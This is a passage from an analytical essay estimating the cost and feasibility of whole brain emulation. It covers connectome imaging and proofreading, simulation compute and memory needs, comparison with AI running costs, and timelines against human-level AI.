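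That is only about a 28-fold reduction from Wellcome's 100,000 person-years, so the 84-fold gain must be relative to a slower method than Wellcome assumed. At Wellcome's implied wages, proofreading would cost $250 to $750 million, and the whole map about $1.3 to $1.9 billion.

Even this assumes that PATHFINDER works everywhere as well as it did in its test on axons in a high-quality block of mouse cortex. Other regions have neurons of different shapes, and missing or damaged sections cause many of the errors that people have to fix. Technicians would also have to cut a whole brain into slabs before slicing it, and the software would have to follow axons across the cuts. Zanichelli and his co-authors think PATHFINDER's result would transform the economics of brain mapping if it holds up in other datasets.

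### Scaling up to a human brain

Nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain yet, although people sometimes repeat one of the projections as if it had already happened. Wellcome's plan called for 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that the same number would take about four years. For comparison, the grant abstract in NIH RePORTER's *BRAIN CONNECTS* describes a project to image 10 cubic millimetres, a fiftieth of a mouse brain, as unprecedentedly large.

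The four-year figure comes from a calculation of scanning time. At 10 nanometres per voxel, a mouse brain contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels. One of the fastest electron microscopes averages about 200 million voxels a second, including downtime, so it would need about 80 years to scan the whole brain. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) gives the volume of a human brain as 1.2 million cubic millimetres, 2,400 times that of a mouse brain, so the same microscope would need about 190,000 years to scan one.

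If each microscope cost $1 million to buy and another $1 million to maintain over four years, the total would be about $95 billion. An estimate of $100 billion for the imaging therefore depends on fairly cheap microscopes, and Zanichelli and his co-authors give prices of up to $10 million each. Multiplying Wellcome's imaging estimate by 2,400 gives $480 to $720 billion.

Expansion microscopy looks much cheaper. The LICONN method, published in 2025, imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse tissue in 6.5 hours with a standard light microscope. At that speed, one microscope would take about 890,000 years to image a human brain. The Allen Institute's light-sheet microscope, which illuminates a whole plane of tissue at once, collects voxels about 56 times as fast. Using it with LICONN would cut the time to about 16,000 years. These light-sheet microscopes cost up to $250,000 each, so buying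 16,000 of them to finish in one year would cost up to $4 billion.

The gap between $100 billion and $4 billion overstates the advantage of light-sheet imaging. Nobody has built a light-sheet system that combines this speed with the resolution needed to trace every neuron, whereas the electron microscopes already exist. The $4 billion covers only the microscopes, and leaves out chemicals, storage, tracing and the staff to process more than a million blocks of tissue. Payne claims a smaller saving, with light-sheet imaging at a tenth of the cost of electron microscopy.

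At two bytes per voxel, images of a human brain would fill 2.4 zettabytes, about 15% of one estimate of the world's storage capacity in 2025. Software can already compress such images 128-fold without making them harder to trace, which would reduce them to about 19 exabytes. Storing that much at a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month would cost about $4.5 billion a year, more than the light-sheet microscopes.

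Proofreading is still the worst problem. At PATHFINDER's reported speed, proofreading a human brain would take about 8.6 million person-years. Even at $10 an hour, that labor alone would cost nearly $180 billion, which is over the $100 billion threshold. Mapping a human connectome requires tracing software that hardly ever needs a person's help.

### How the choice of detail changes the bill

These sums are for a map of the neurons' shapes and connections, which reveals little about their receptors and ion channels. Expansion microscopy can show specific molecules with fluorescent antibodies, but only about five kinds in one pass. To see more, technicians have to wash the tissue, stain it again and image it again. If every pass takes as long as the first, the microscope bill for a one-year human scan grows like this:

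| Kinds of molecule labelled | Passes | Microscopes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | $4 billion |
| 20 | 4 | $16 billion |
| 100 | 20 | $80 billion |
| 200 | 40 | $160 billion |

Researchers have managed about 20 labels so far. Schons warns that modelling a neuron accurately might turn out to require hundreds.

Two shortcuts can lower the cost. If all cells of a type have the same ion channels, researchers can measure the channels in a small sample of that type and infer the rest. The LICONN team also trained a network to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from structure alone. Neither shortcut can detect differences between individual synapses that don't show in their structure, such as which ones are silent.

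Finer resolution is even more expensive, because halving the width of a voxel multiplies the number of voxels by eight. Gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between cells, are about 2 nanometres wide. Imaging at 2 nanometres instead of 10 would take 125 times as many voxels, so labelling a protein found in the junctions is much cheaper.

Leaving something out can also be a permanent mistake, because mapping destroys the brain. Some electron microscopy methods discard each layer after photographing it. Others keep the sections, so researchers can stain and image them again, but they can't recover molecules that the original chemicals washed away. With either method, researchers also can't go back and record how the living neurons responded.

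Researchers copying a generic brain could pay to map another donor's brain if the first scan missed something. Someone copying a particular person has only one brain to work with, which is a good reason to measure more than current models need. It is also a reason to scan a mouse brain, build the copy and find out what is missing before scanning a human brain.

### How far prices could fall

Schons thinks that recent advances make a mouse connectome possible in about five years for $100 million. Even if PATHFINDER made proofreading free, imaging and automatic tracing would still cost about $1 billion at Wellcome's prices, so his figure requires those steps to become cheaper too. Payne expects expansion microscopy to cut the cost of imaging tenfold and more efficient software to cut that of tracing by a factor of 10 to 100. Together these would reduce the combined cost of the two steps to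 between $28 million and $110 million.

Payne's organisation, the non-profit E11 Bio, is developing a method called PRISM that would make most proofreading unnecessary. Viruses carry genes into neurons, and each neuron makes its own random combination of protein tags, which works as a barcode. With 18 tags there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible barcodes. About 270 of a mouse's neurons would share each barcode, but those neurons would rarely be neighbours. If the software loses track of an axon at a damaged section, it can search for the same barcode on the other side.

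*E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports better tracing in a pilot study of the mouse hippocampus. The evidence so far is small in scale, and E11 Bio has an interest in its own method. A whole brain would need barcodes in nearly every neuron, but a virus cited by Zanichelli and colleagues reaches only 5% to 20% of the brain's cells when injected into the blood. A human would also have to receive the barcode genes while alive, because dead neurons can't make the barcodes.

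Ordinary tracing is also getting cheaper. Huang and colleagues found that their software could deliver 90% of the value of one proofreading procedure for 20% of the cost. *Probe-EM* (2026) reports that a tool that needs no training of its own cut manual proofreading time by 33.4%. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (2026) tests whether general-purpose AI models can spot errors that experts corrected in mouse, fly, human and zebrafish tissue.

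AI could quite plausibly take over most of the proofreading. But Januszewski and Rieger, who work on PATHFINDER's successors at Google, still described whole mammalian brains as "far out of reach" in April 2026. AI also speeds up the fixing, staining and imaging much less, since these depend on chemistry and machinery.

Schons estimates that if proofreading becomes basically automatic, a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. He multiplies by 1,000 to get about $100 billion for a first human one. A human brain has roughly 1,000 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, but it has 2,400 times the volume, and once tracing is cheap, most of the cost depends on volume. At that ratio, a $200 million mouse connectome implies a $480 billion human one. For a human connectome to cost $100 billion, the price of a mouse connectome would have to fall to about $42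 million. Payne thinks that later mouse connectomes, made after the microscopes are paid for, could cost tens of millions of dollars, or perhaps as little as $10 million.

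## What it would cost to run a brain copy

Mapping a brain is a one-off expense, but a copy needs computers for as long as it runs. A copy of a human brain with moderately detailed neurons, running at normal speed, would probably cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour. That figure is very uncertain, because nobody knows how much detail is enough, and each further level of detail can multiply the computation by a thousand or more.

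### Computing by level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing a human brain would need at each level by multiplying three numbers:

operations per second = parts × operations per part per step × steps per second

An operation here is a single addition or multiplication. The table's last column gives the number of zeros each level adds to the one before it.

| Level | Name | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Orders of magnitude added |
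|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Analog network population | 50 | 10¹⁵ | |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 3 |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | 10,000 | 10²² | 4 |
| 6 | Metabolome | 1 million | 10²⁵ | 3 |
| 7 | Proteome | 10 million | 10²⁶ | 1 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 100 million | 10²⁷ | 1 |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | 1 billion | 10³⁰ | 3 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 310 trillion | 10⁴³ | 13 |

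The roadmap gives no processing estimate for levels 1, 2 and 11. The huge jump at level 10 comes mostly from shorter time steps, which shrink from a microsecond to a femtosecond and so multiply the work by a billion. The number of parts also grows 10,000-fold.

Most of the practical argument is about the jump from level 4 to level 5, which may be smaller than the roadmap's totals suggest. For level 4, the roadmap assumes 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations and 1,000 steps a second, which multiply to 10¹⁹ operations a second, but it gives the total as 10¹⁸. For level 5, it assumes 10¹⁵ compartments at 1,000 operations per millisecond, which comes to 10²¹ operations a second, but it gives 10²². With both totals corrected, level 5 needs 100 times as much computing as level 4, not 10,000 times.

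Sandberg and Bostrom also forecast when $1 million would buy enough computing for each level. For level 4, they gave 2019 if prices followed the supercomputer trend and 2042 if they followed the trend for ordinary computers. The 2019 date was far too optimistic. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the supercomputer El Capitan passed 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2024, but machines of that class typically cost about $600 million.

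Simulating the copy's body and surroundings would add little computation. By the roadmap's estimates, the body and a convincing virtual world would together need several hundred trillion operations a second, less than a thousandth of what level 4 requires.

### One human copy, step by step

Zanichelli and colleagues use a middling case as a reference point. Each neuron has five compartments with Hodgkin-Huxley ion channels, and each synapse temporarily weakens or strengthens with use. The synapses don't change lastingly, so this is a frozen copy. The model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 a second. The calculation for a human brain goes like this:

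1. Each neuron takes about 3.45 million operations a second, so 86 billion of them take 3 × 10¹⁷.
2. Each synapse takes about 8 operations per step, or 80,000 a second, so 170 trillion of them take nearly 1.4 × 10¹⁹.
3. The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 98% of it for synapses.
4. An H100, an Nvidia chip that AI companies use in large numbers, can do 67 trillion suitable operations a second, so the copy needs about 209,000 of them.

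This is level 5 on the roadmap's list, but it needs 700 times less computing than the roadmap estimates for that level, mainly because Sandberg and Bostrom allowed 10,000 compartments per neuron instead of five. Some modellers think hundreds might be necessary, so the level alone is a poor guide to how much computing a brain copy would need.

The H100's advertised speed is much higher than 67 trillion operations a second, but it depends on circuits built to multiply dense tables of numbers. A brain's connections are sparse and irregular, so a brain model can't make much use of those circuits. Without them, xAI's Colossus cluster, with 100,000 H100s, would manage about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or twice that with less precise numbers. That is barely enough to run a human brain even in theory, though Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that a cluster like Colossus could do it.

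In practice it would fall well short, because the chips also have to fetch the data. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes and the program reads every synapse at each step, it has to read 27 billion billion bytes a second. An H100 can read about 3 trillion bytes a second from its memory, so the job would take 9 million chips, which makes this an impractical way to run a brain copy.

### Why memory becomes the limit

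Nearly all of that work is unnecessary. Cortical neurons fire perhaps one to five times a second, so no spike arrives at a given synapse in more than 99.9% of the steps. An event-driven program calculates a synapse's state only when a spike reaches it.

This is possible because the synapse's behaviour between spikes is predictable. In the model that Zanichelli and colleagues chose, each spike uses up part of the synapse's resources, which then recover. If R is the fraction left just after a spike and τ is the time constant of recovery, the fraction available after a time t is

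1 − (1 − R) · e^(−t/τ)

The program can calculate a synapse's state after half a second with one formula instead of 5,000 small steps. Handling each spike takes about 100 operations. At one spike a second, all the synapses together need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second instead of 1.4 × 10¹⁹. The total, including the neurons, drops to about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which about 4,700 H100s could handle if they ran constantly at full speed.

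They would waste some, because chips have to send each other spikes and look up synapses scattered across their memory. Zanichelli and colleagues add that Hodgkin-Huxley neurons are hard to run this way, since their voltages change continuously, and that the savings shrink in dense networks with many spikes.

But an idle synapse still takes up memory. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses fill 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and the extra variables needed for lasting changes could double that. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so

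3 petabytes / 80 gigabytes = 37,500 chips, and 5 petabytes / 80 gigabytes = 62,500 chips

Actual simulations suggest this is about right. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) fitted 2.53 billion synapses onto each 64-gigabyte chip in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, and 50% more in their densest tests. At those densities, 170 trillion synapses would need between 36,000 and 54,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The synapses filled the memory even though the simulated neurons were point neurons, which are very simple.

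A published estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s per copy is therefore mostly too low for a model that keeps every synapse at this level of detail. The table shows how much room different numbers of chips leave, and what they would cost at a typical cloud price of $2 per chip per hour.

| H100s | Total memory (petabytes) | Bytes per synapse | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 4.7 | $20,000 |
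| 20,000 | 1.6 | 9.4 | $40,000 |
| 40,000 | 3.2 | 19 | $80,000 |
| 62,500 | 5 | 29 | $125,000 |

The address of a synapse's target alone takes about 4.5 bytes. Programs can shorten these addresses by grouping neurons that share a chip, but 4.7 bytes still leaves little room for each synapse's strength and recent history. The lower estimates rely on storing numbers less precisely and deleting the weakest 50% to 90% of synapses. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still work after these changes. Weak synapses may matter a good deal in total, and averaging doesn't protect against a systematic omission like deleting them all.

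The usual central estimate is that a brain copy would need 20,000 chips, which would cost $40,000 an hour. Running it day and night would cost about $350 million a year. The chips alone would draw about 14 megawatts, compared with about 20 watts for a brain.

Faster processors alone won't fix this. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has roughly tripled every two years, while the speed of reading memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, ten years of growth multiplies processing speed by 243, memory speed by about 10 and link speed by about 5.

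All these prices are for running a finished model. Fitting its parameters to data would take many more runs, and Zanichelli and colleagues found too little information to estimate that cost.

### The largest simulations so far

Researchers have simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains. The Digital Twin Brain, which Lu and colleagues published in 2024, had 86 billion point neurons on 14,012 graphics chips. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), an earlier account of the project, reports that one second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired 7 times a second on average. At 30 times a second it took nearly 119 seconds, the source of the often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) attributes the limits on size and speed to memory and communication rather than arithmetic.

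| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Type of neuron | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Twin Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 | Point | 65–119 |
| Human-scale cerebellum, K computer | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 80 | Point | 578 |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | Nearly 10 million | 26 billion | About 2,700 | Compartments | 32 |
| Macaque visual cortex, 32 graphics chips | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 5,900 | Point | 15 |

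The mouse cortex simulation is the newest of these. In November 2025 the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo announced that its researchers and the Allen Institute had simulated 86 connected regions on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The speed in the table comes from a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

JUPITER, a newer supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, should be able to hold a network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, according to a projection by Golosio and colleagues. Their largest actual runs used 1,024 chips on the Italian machine Leonardo, with about 230 million neurons. For bigger networks, they had four processes each build their share of the network without running it, and based the projection on the results. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reports that a team at Jülich had demonstrated that a cortex-sized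 network could run on JUPITER, but the paper only projects that the machine could hold one.

None of these neuron counts measures how closely a model resembles a brain. A computer takes about as long to update 86 billion neurons with random connections as 86 billion with the right ones. The Digital Twin Brain took its large-scale wiring from scans that divided the brain into blocks 3 millimetres wide, each of which would contain about two million neurons on average. Its connections were otherwise random, and Golosio and colleagues point out that the program doesn't store individual synapses. This saves a lot of memory, but such a model can't store what a particular person has learned.

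The Digital Twin Brain matched brain scans well, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex and above 0.98 in the regions that received input. But the model had been adjusted to fit scans of this kind, which reveal little about individual cells. The cerebellum model arguably passed a more informative test, although it ran far more slowly. It reproduced a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene, and its Purkinje cells fired at rates within the range found in animals.

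Even the number of synapses can be misleading. EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* describes a model of one hemisphere of the human cortex with only 3.5 million neurons but 42 billion synapses. That model has more synapses than the Fugaku model, but the Fugaku model includes much more detail inside each neuron. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who helped to lead the Fugaku work, told GeekWire that a model can run at this scale and still be incomplete or inaccurate. He thinks simulations on the scale of a monkey brain are now technically possible but would need much more experimental data to be realistic.

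### Matching what the brain does

A machine might do what a brain does without calculating the state of every synapse. Estimates of the computing this would take are much lower. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known early one by comparing the retina with computer vision, most fully in his 1998 essay *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*:

1. The retina sends its results to the brain through about a million nerve fibres, each of which reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image about 10 times a second.
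2. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one such edge or movement.
3. The retina's work is therefore worth about 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

However, the retina does more than detect edges and movement, and it stores no memories. The last step, scaling up by size, is also questionable. The retina has roughly 100 million neurons, so scaling up by the number of neurons instead would change the multiplier from 100,000 to 860 and the answer to about 10¹². A similar calculation by Ralph Merkle, which Sandberg and Bostrom list beside Moravec's, gave a range of 10¹² to 10¹⁴.

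In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, compared four ways of making such an estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*

- **Mechanisms.** Count the events in the brain that seem to matter for its tasks. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, and 1 to 100 operations per spike, this gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.
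- **Functions.** Find a program that does the work of one part of the brain and scale up its computing, as Moravec did. Carlsmith looked at the retina and also at image-recognition networks, which do some of what the visual cortex does.
- **Physical limits.** At body temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain using 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more operations than that.
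- **Communication.** Compare how much information the brain's parts can send each other with what a computer's parts can. Carlsmith thought this method promising but didn't draw a firm estimate from it.

He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ are needed. Fifteen H100s, each performing 67 trillion operations a second, could supply 10¹⁵ for about $30 an hour.

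### What the gap means

The copy with five-compartment neurons needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, about 14,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. Some of that gap may come from biological detail that doesn't matter for thinking, but much of it comes from the method of calculation. An event-driven program does the same work with about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which cuts the gap to a factor of 320. Its synapses alone need 1.7 × 10¹⁶, which is within the range that Carlsmith got by counting mechanisms. Most of the rest goes on the neurons' compartments and ion channels, so the amount of computation needed depends largely on how much of a neuron a copy must contain.

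The two approaches differ more clearly in memory. Fifteen H100s hold 1.2 terabytes, or about one bit for every 18 synapses in a human brain. If Carlsmith's figure is right and such a small machine has enough memory, it would have to store its knowledge much more compactly than a list of synapses does, so it wouldn't be a copy in any ordinary sense.

Both figures are estimates, because a brain doesn't add and multiply numbers the way a chip does, so nobody can count its operations. The larger figure is the computing power needed to run a particular model that nobody has shown to be good enough, and it would be too low if learning depended on the chemistry of each synapse. The smaller one is Carlsmith's judgement after weighing several rough methods, and it gives no information about how to write the software.

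### The price of an hour's thought

If everything works and a copy of a skilled professional runs at normal speed on 20,000 chips, an hour of its thought would cost $40,000. An hour of the professional's own time might cost $200, so the copy would be 200 times as expensive.

Running the copy faster would lower the cost of each hour of thought, because the same chips would produce more thought per hour. But the chips have to exchange spikes and finish each 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time before they start the next. At five times normal speed, each step can take at most 20 microseconds, and calculating the neurons alone would take about 11. Five times normal speed is therefore probably near the limit for 20,000 H100s, and would cut the cost to $8,000 per hour of thought. This is optimistic, since existing human-scale simulations run much slower than real time. At 1/120 of normal speed,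 an hour of thought on the same chips would cost $4.8 million.

Compared with AI, the copy looks even more expensive. A language model could write a 2,000-word memo for 3 to 9 cents, based on about 3,000 tokens (the pieces of words in which language models read and write) at $10 to $30 per million. If the copy took three hours to write the memo, it would cost $120,000, over a million times as much. A model may produce far more text while working out what to write, but even with 100,000 tokens of reasoning, its memo would cost only $1 to $3. The 20,000 chips could instead run more than 1,000 instances of a large AI model at once, at 8 to 16 chips each.

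The supply of chips would also limit the number of copies. By one forecast, the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If they did nothing else, they could run 2,000 copies.

This is a strong objection to copying brains as a source of cheap labour. It matters much less for research, where scientists could use a minute of activity, costing under $700, to answer a question they couldn't answer with a living brain. Someone who wants to survive as a copy also wouldn't judge the price by the market value of the copy's work, though few people could afford $350 million a year.

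### Ways to make it cheaper

Using simpler neurons would reduce the computation but hardly change the cost, because storing the synapses would still take tens of thousands of chips. A point neuron takes at most about 40 operations per millisecond, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, so using point neurons would reduce the whole event-driven calculation to about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, which 300 chips could handle.

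Simplifying the synapses saves more. If each synapse had only a fixed strength and a short address, 4 bytes might be enough to store it. All 170 trillion would then fit on 8,500 chips, at $17,000 an hour. Several such copies of one brain could also share a single stored set of synapses, much as many users share the same AI model. Copies that learn can't do this, because their synapses soon differ. A network of point neurons with fixed synapses is still a copy, though a coarser one, as long as it keeps the original's connections. But it couldn't learn, so it would have the same amnesia as any other frozen copy.

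Special hardware could cut the cost without giving up any detail. AI chips are a poor fit for brain models because they combine a moderate amount of expensive memory with far more arithmetic capacity than the models would use. Neuromorphic chips, which process spikes as they arrive, are a better fit. Helmholtz's *Faster than the Biological Model* (2022) describes a record-breaking simulation of about a cubic millimetre of cortex, with 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, on unconventional hardware. The largest neuromorphic system that Zanichelli and colleagues mention, Intel's Hala Point, has 1.15 billion neurons but only 128 billion synapses. Matching a human brain would take 75 of these systems for the neurons, but more than 1,300 for the synapses.

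Distillation could save far more than either. Engineers would run the full copy, record its activity and train a smaller network on the recordings. Whether the result is still a copy depends on what the network is trained to match. If it replaces the equations inside one neuron, as the deep network trained on a rat's layer 5 cell could, the model still reproduces the brain's internal causes at the level of neurons. If each network replaces a whole region and learns only the spikes going in and out, the regions still affect one another as they did, but everything inside them is an imitation. If a network learns only what the copy says and does, it is a simulation of the person, like the language model trained on a diary, though trained on much better data.

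That last kind of distillation would probably save the most, because the network could drop whatever doesn't show in behaviour. It is also the least reliable kind for reproducing a particular person. The network might learn a few seconds of behaviour fairly easily, but to learn how someone's beliefs and memories change over a year, it may need examples that last a year. At $40,000 an hour, one such example would cost $350 million at normal speed, and producing it would mean making a copy of someone live through that year as training data. Distillation also doesn't avoid the earlier costs, since somebody must first scan a brain and get the full copy working.

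Cheaper chips would eventually make copies affordable in absolute terms. Sandberg and Bostrom found that memory prices fell tenfold every 4.8 years up to 2007. At that pace, $40,000 would fall to $200 in about 11 years. But AI systems run on the same chips, so falling prices would do little to close the cost gap between them and a copy.

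## What this implies for building human-level AI

People draw four conclusions about AI from facts about brains: that human-level machines are possible, that copying a brain is one way to build them, that today's AI lacks something only neuroscience can supply, and that an AI built like a brain would be safer. The argument that human-level machines are possible is sound, but it implies very little about when or how they could be built. The other three conclusions need extra assumptions, for which the evidence is mixed at best.

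### What the existence of brains proves

A human brain is a physical object that thinks at a human level, so physics allows such objects. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses about 20 watts, so they don't have to be large or use much power. Evolution produced it without planning ahead or understanding intelligence, so a builder doesn't strictly need that understanding either.

The argument applies to computers only if a computer can calculate whatever in a brain affects behaviour. Penrose rejects that premise, but he could still accept that a machine might think as humans do if it used the same physics as the brain.

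We can know that something is possible without knowing when people will manage to build it. People saw birds fly long before anyone built an airplane. Physicists had worked out by the end of the 1930s that the Sun runs on nuclear fusion, but there is still no commercial fusion power station. Engineers also can't copy the Sun's method, because it relies on the Sun's own gravity to hold the fuel together.

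Blind evolution's success in producing human intelligence doesn't show that engineers should find it fairly easy to build, though some people argue that it does. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explained the problem in 2012. Even if intelligent life evolves on only one in a billion billion suitable planets, anyone who wonders how hard it was must live on one of those planets. We would therefore observe our own existence whether evolving intelligence was easy or nearly impossible. Crows and octopuses are better evidence, since their cleverness evolved separately from ours and we could have existed without it, but they don't show how hard the last step to human-level thought was.

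Computing power doesn't give a date either. If Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second is right, a person who learns for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, uses

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. That is 20 times the estimate for a brain, and GPT-4 still couldn't do most people's jobs. A brain starts life with learning rules that evolution supplied, and we can know that brains work without knowing what those rules are.

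### Copying a brain instead of understanding one

Copying a brain appeals to people who doubt that anyone will have a theory of intelligence soon, because it requires only the brain's wiring and the local rules for its parts.

*Against Whole Brain Emulation* objects that this is unlike running old software on a new computer, where most of the complexity is in the software and little is in the emulator. But the two cases are probably alike in how their data is divided. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, posted on LessWrong by djbinder in April 2026, estimates that a human brain's wiring would fill about 2 petabytes, and the rules for how neurons work would have to be extremely intricate to need as much. A better reason to distrust the comparison is that people who write emulators can usually look up what the old chip does, while no one has a manual for a neuron.

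The rules would have to come from measurement. djbinder imagines a long list in which each entry records how a neuron of a certain type and state changes over some period after some input. For each entry, a laboratory would grow neurons in a dish for one to three months, stimulate them, kill them and examine their molecules, at a cost of about $30 to $100. Testing 3,000 types of cell in ten chemical environments, with ten patterns of input and ten lengths of time, would produce 3 million entries and cost $90 million to $300 million. Two more factors with ten values each would raise the cost to between $9 billion and $30 billion. So data can replace theory only if few factors matter, and identifying those factors would take some theory.

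Schons gives what he considers optimistic dates and budgets. The estimates for mice and humans assume that someone first succeeds with a smaller brain.

| Brain | When | Cost | How far off he could easily be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a million neurons, such as a fly's | About 2029–2034 | About $100 million | No figure |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Ten times the cost, ten more years |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | Ten times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

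The first human copy would arrive in the 2090s at the far end of that range. The human budget also looks low compared with his own estimate of about $100 billion for a first human connectome, unless mapping gets much cheaper. He expects the first copies to be generic brains, built from many individuals' data.

Other estimates are similar. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in 2008 that a human emulation would be possible before mid-century if technology kept improving and the work received enough money. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives Sandberg's median date as 2064 and reports that researchers tend to expect the first human-level AI to come from another method.

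### Which is likely to come first

Forecasts for AI vary widely, but most are earlier than these. djbinder expects human-level AI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. When AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, compared with 2060 when the same question was asked a year earlier. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* says that human-level AI is more likely than not to take more than 20 years, and predicts that almost nobody will agree.

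djbinder goes a little too far in claiming that the two sets of dates hardly overlap, because the survey's date of 2047 is about the same as Schons's date for a human copy. But Schons's date is optimistic and his margin of error extends later, while the survey predates the AI models of 2025 and 2026.

AI's results are also far ahead of brain emulation's. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and models have improved since. BAAIWorm, which djbinder considers the most advanced simulation of a whole animal, includes fewer than half of a worm's neurons and can't learn. Even Eon Systems, the start-up behind the simulated fly, seems to take advanced AI for granted. It promises an engineering sprint instead of decades of research, but it titled its pitch *Brain emulation so humans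 can flourish in a world with superintelligence*.

A very capable AI could presumably help to finish an emulation. According to djbinder, even that would take a while, because much of the work involves living or chemically treated tissue:

- 3 to 12 months to measure how neurons change, since each batch needs one to three months to mature
- 2 to 4 months to scan a mouse brain, run the copy and compare it with the animal
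- 2 to 4 months to prepare and scan a human brain

That adds up to 7 to 20 months if nothing overlaps, though djbinder expects several years in their own summary. Schons also doubts that AI can speed up a long chain of laboratory steps as much as it speeds up programming.

Brain emulation could come first if AI progress stalls for technical reasons, governments halt it for a long time, or emulation gets far more money.

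A halt would have to last for decades. If one began in 2026 and had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 32% chance (0.95²²) of lasting until 2048 and about a 14% chance of lasting until Sandberg's date of 2064.

djbinder considers a different case, in which a halt begins when AI is nearly good enough to finish an emulation within a year. Let h be the chance per month that the halt collapses, T the months needed to finish, and Δ the months saved by earlier investment. The investment matters only if the halt would have collapsed during the months saved, which has a probability of about

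hΔ · e^(−hT)

The chance that the investment makes a difference is highest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). djbinder estimates that spending $100 million beforehand would save about 0.3 months. With T = 12, the chance is less than 1% even in the most favourable case.

More money could do more than that if it came early and in large amounts. By djbinder's estimate, fewer than 500 people work on brain emulation, with funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. AI companies spend thousands of times as much. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a plan that davidad thought might produce human uploads before 2040 with unlimited funding. Money can buy thousands of microscopes to run in parallel, but it helps less with finding out how a brain changes over a year, because each result still takes a year.

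### Does AI need something only brains can teach it?

The best-supported criticism of current AI is that it doesn't keep learning while in use. A company trains a language model, freezes its weights and releases it. The model can use whatever is in the current conversation, and developers can give it notes to consult, but neither changes the network. This limitation is much like that of the frozen brain copy or Henry Molaison.

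In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that language models don't learn on the job as people do. He compared the way people try to improve a model's work to teaching the saxophone by stopping each student at the first mistake, sending them away and writing instructions for the next one, who has never played. Nobody would learn the saxophone that way. Patel guessed that AI would learn on the job as easily as a human by about 2032. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued later in 2025 that language models imitate what people have written and cannot learn from the results of their own actions.

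But Patel and Sutton's complaint about a missing ability doesn't imply that neuroscience has to supply it. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the brain-theory company Numenta, comes closer to claiming that neuroscience is needed. He thinks that the cortex consists of many similar columns, each of which learns models of objects by moving a sensor over them. In 2025 his Thousand Brains Project reported that software built on this idea could learn household objects, such as cups and bananas, one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. This is a useful demonstration, but recognising such objects is still far from the work that language models do.

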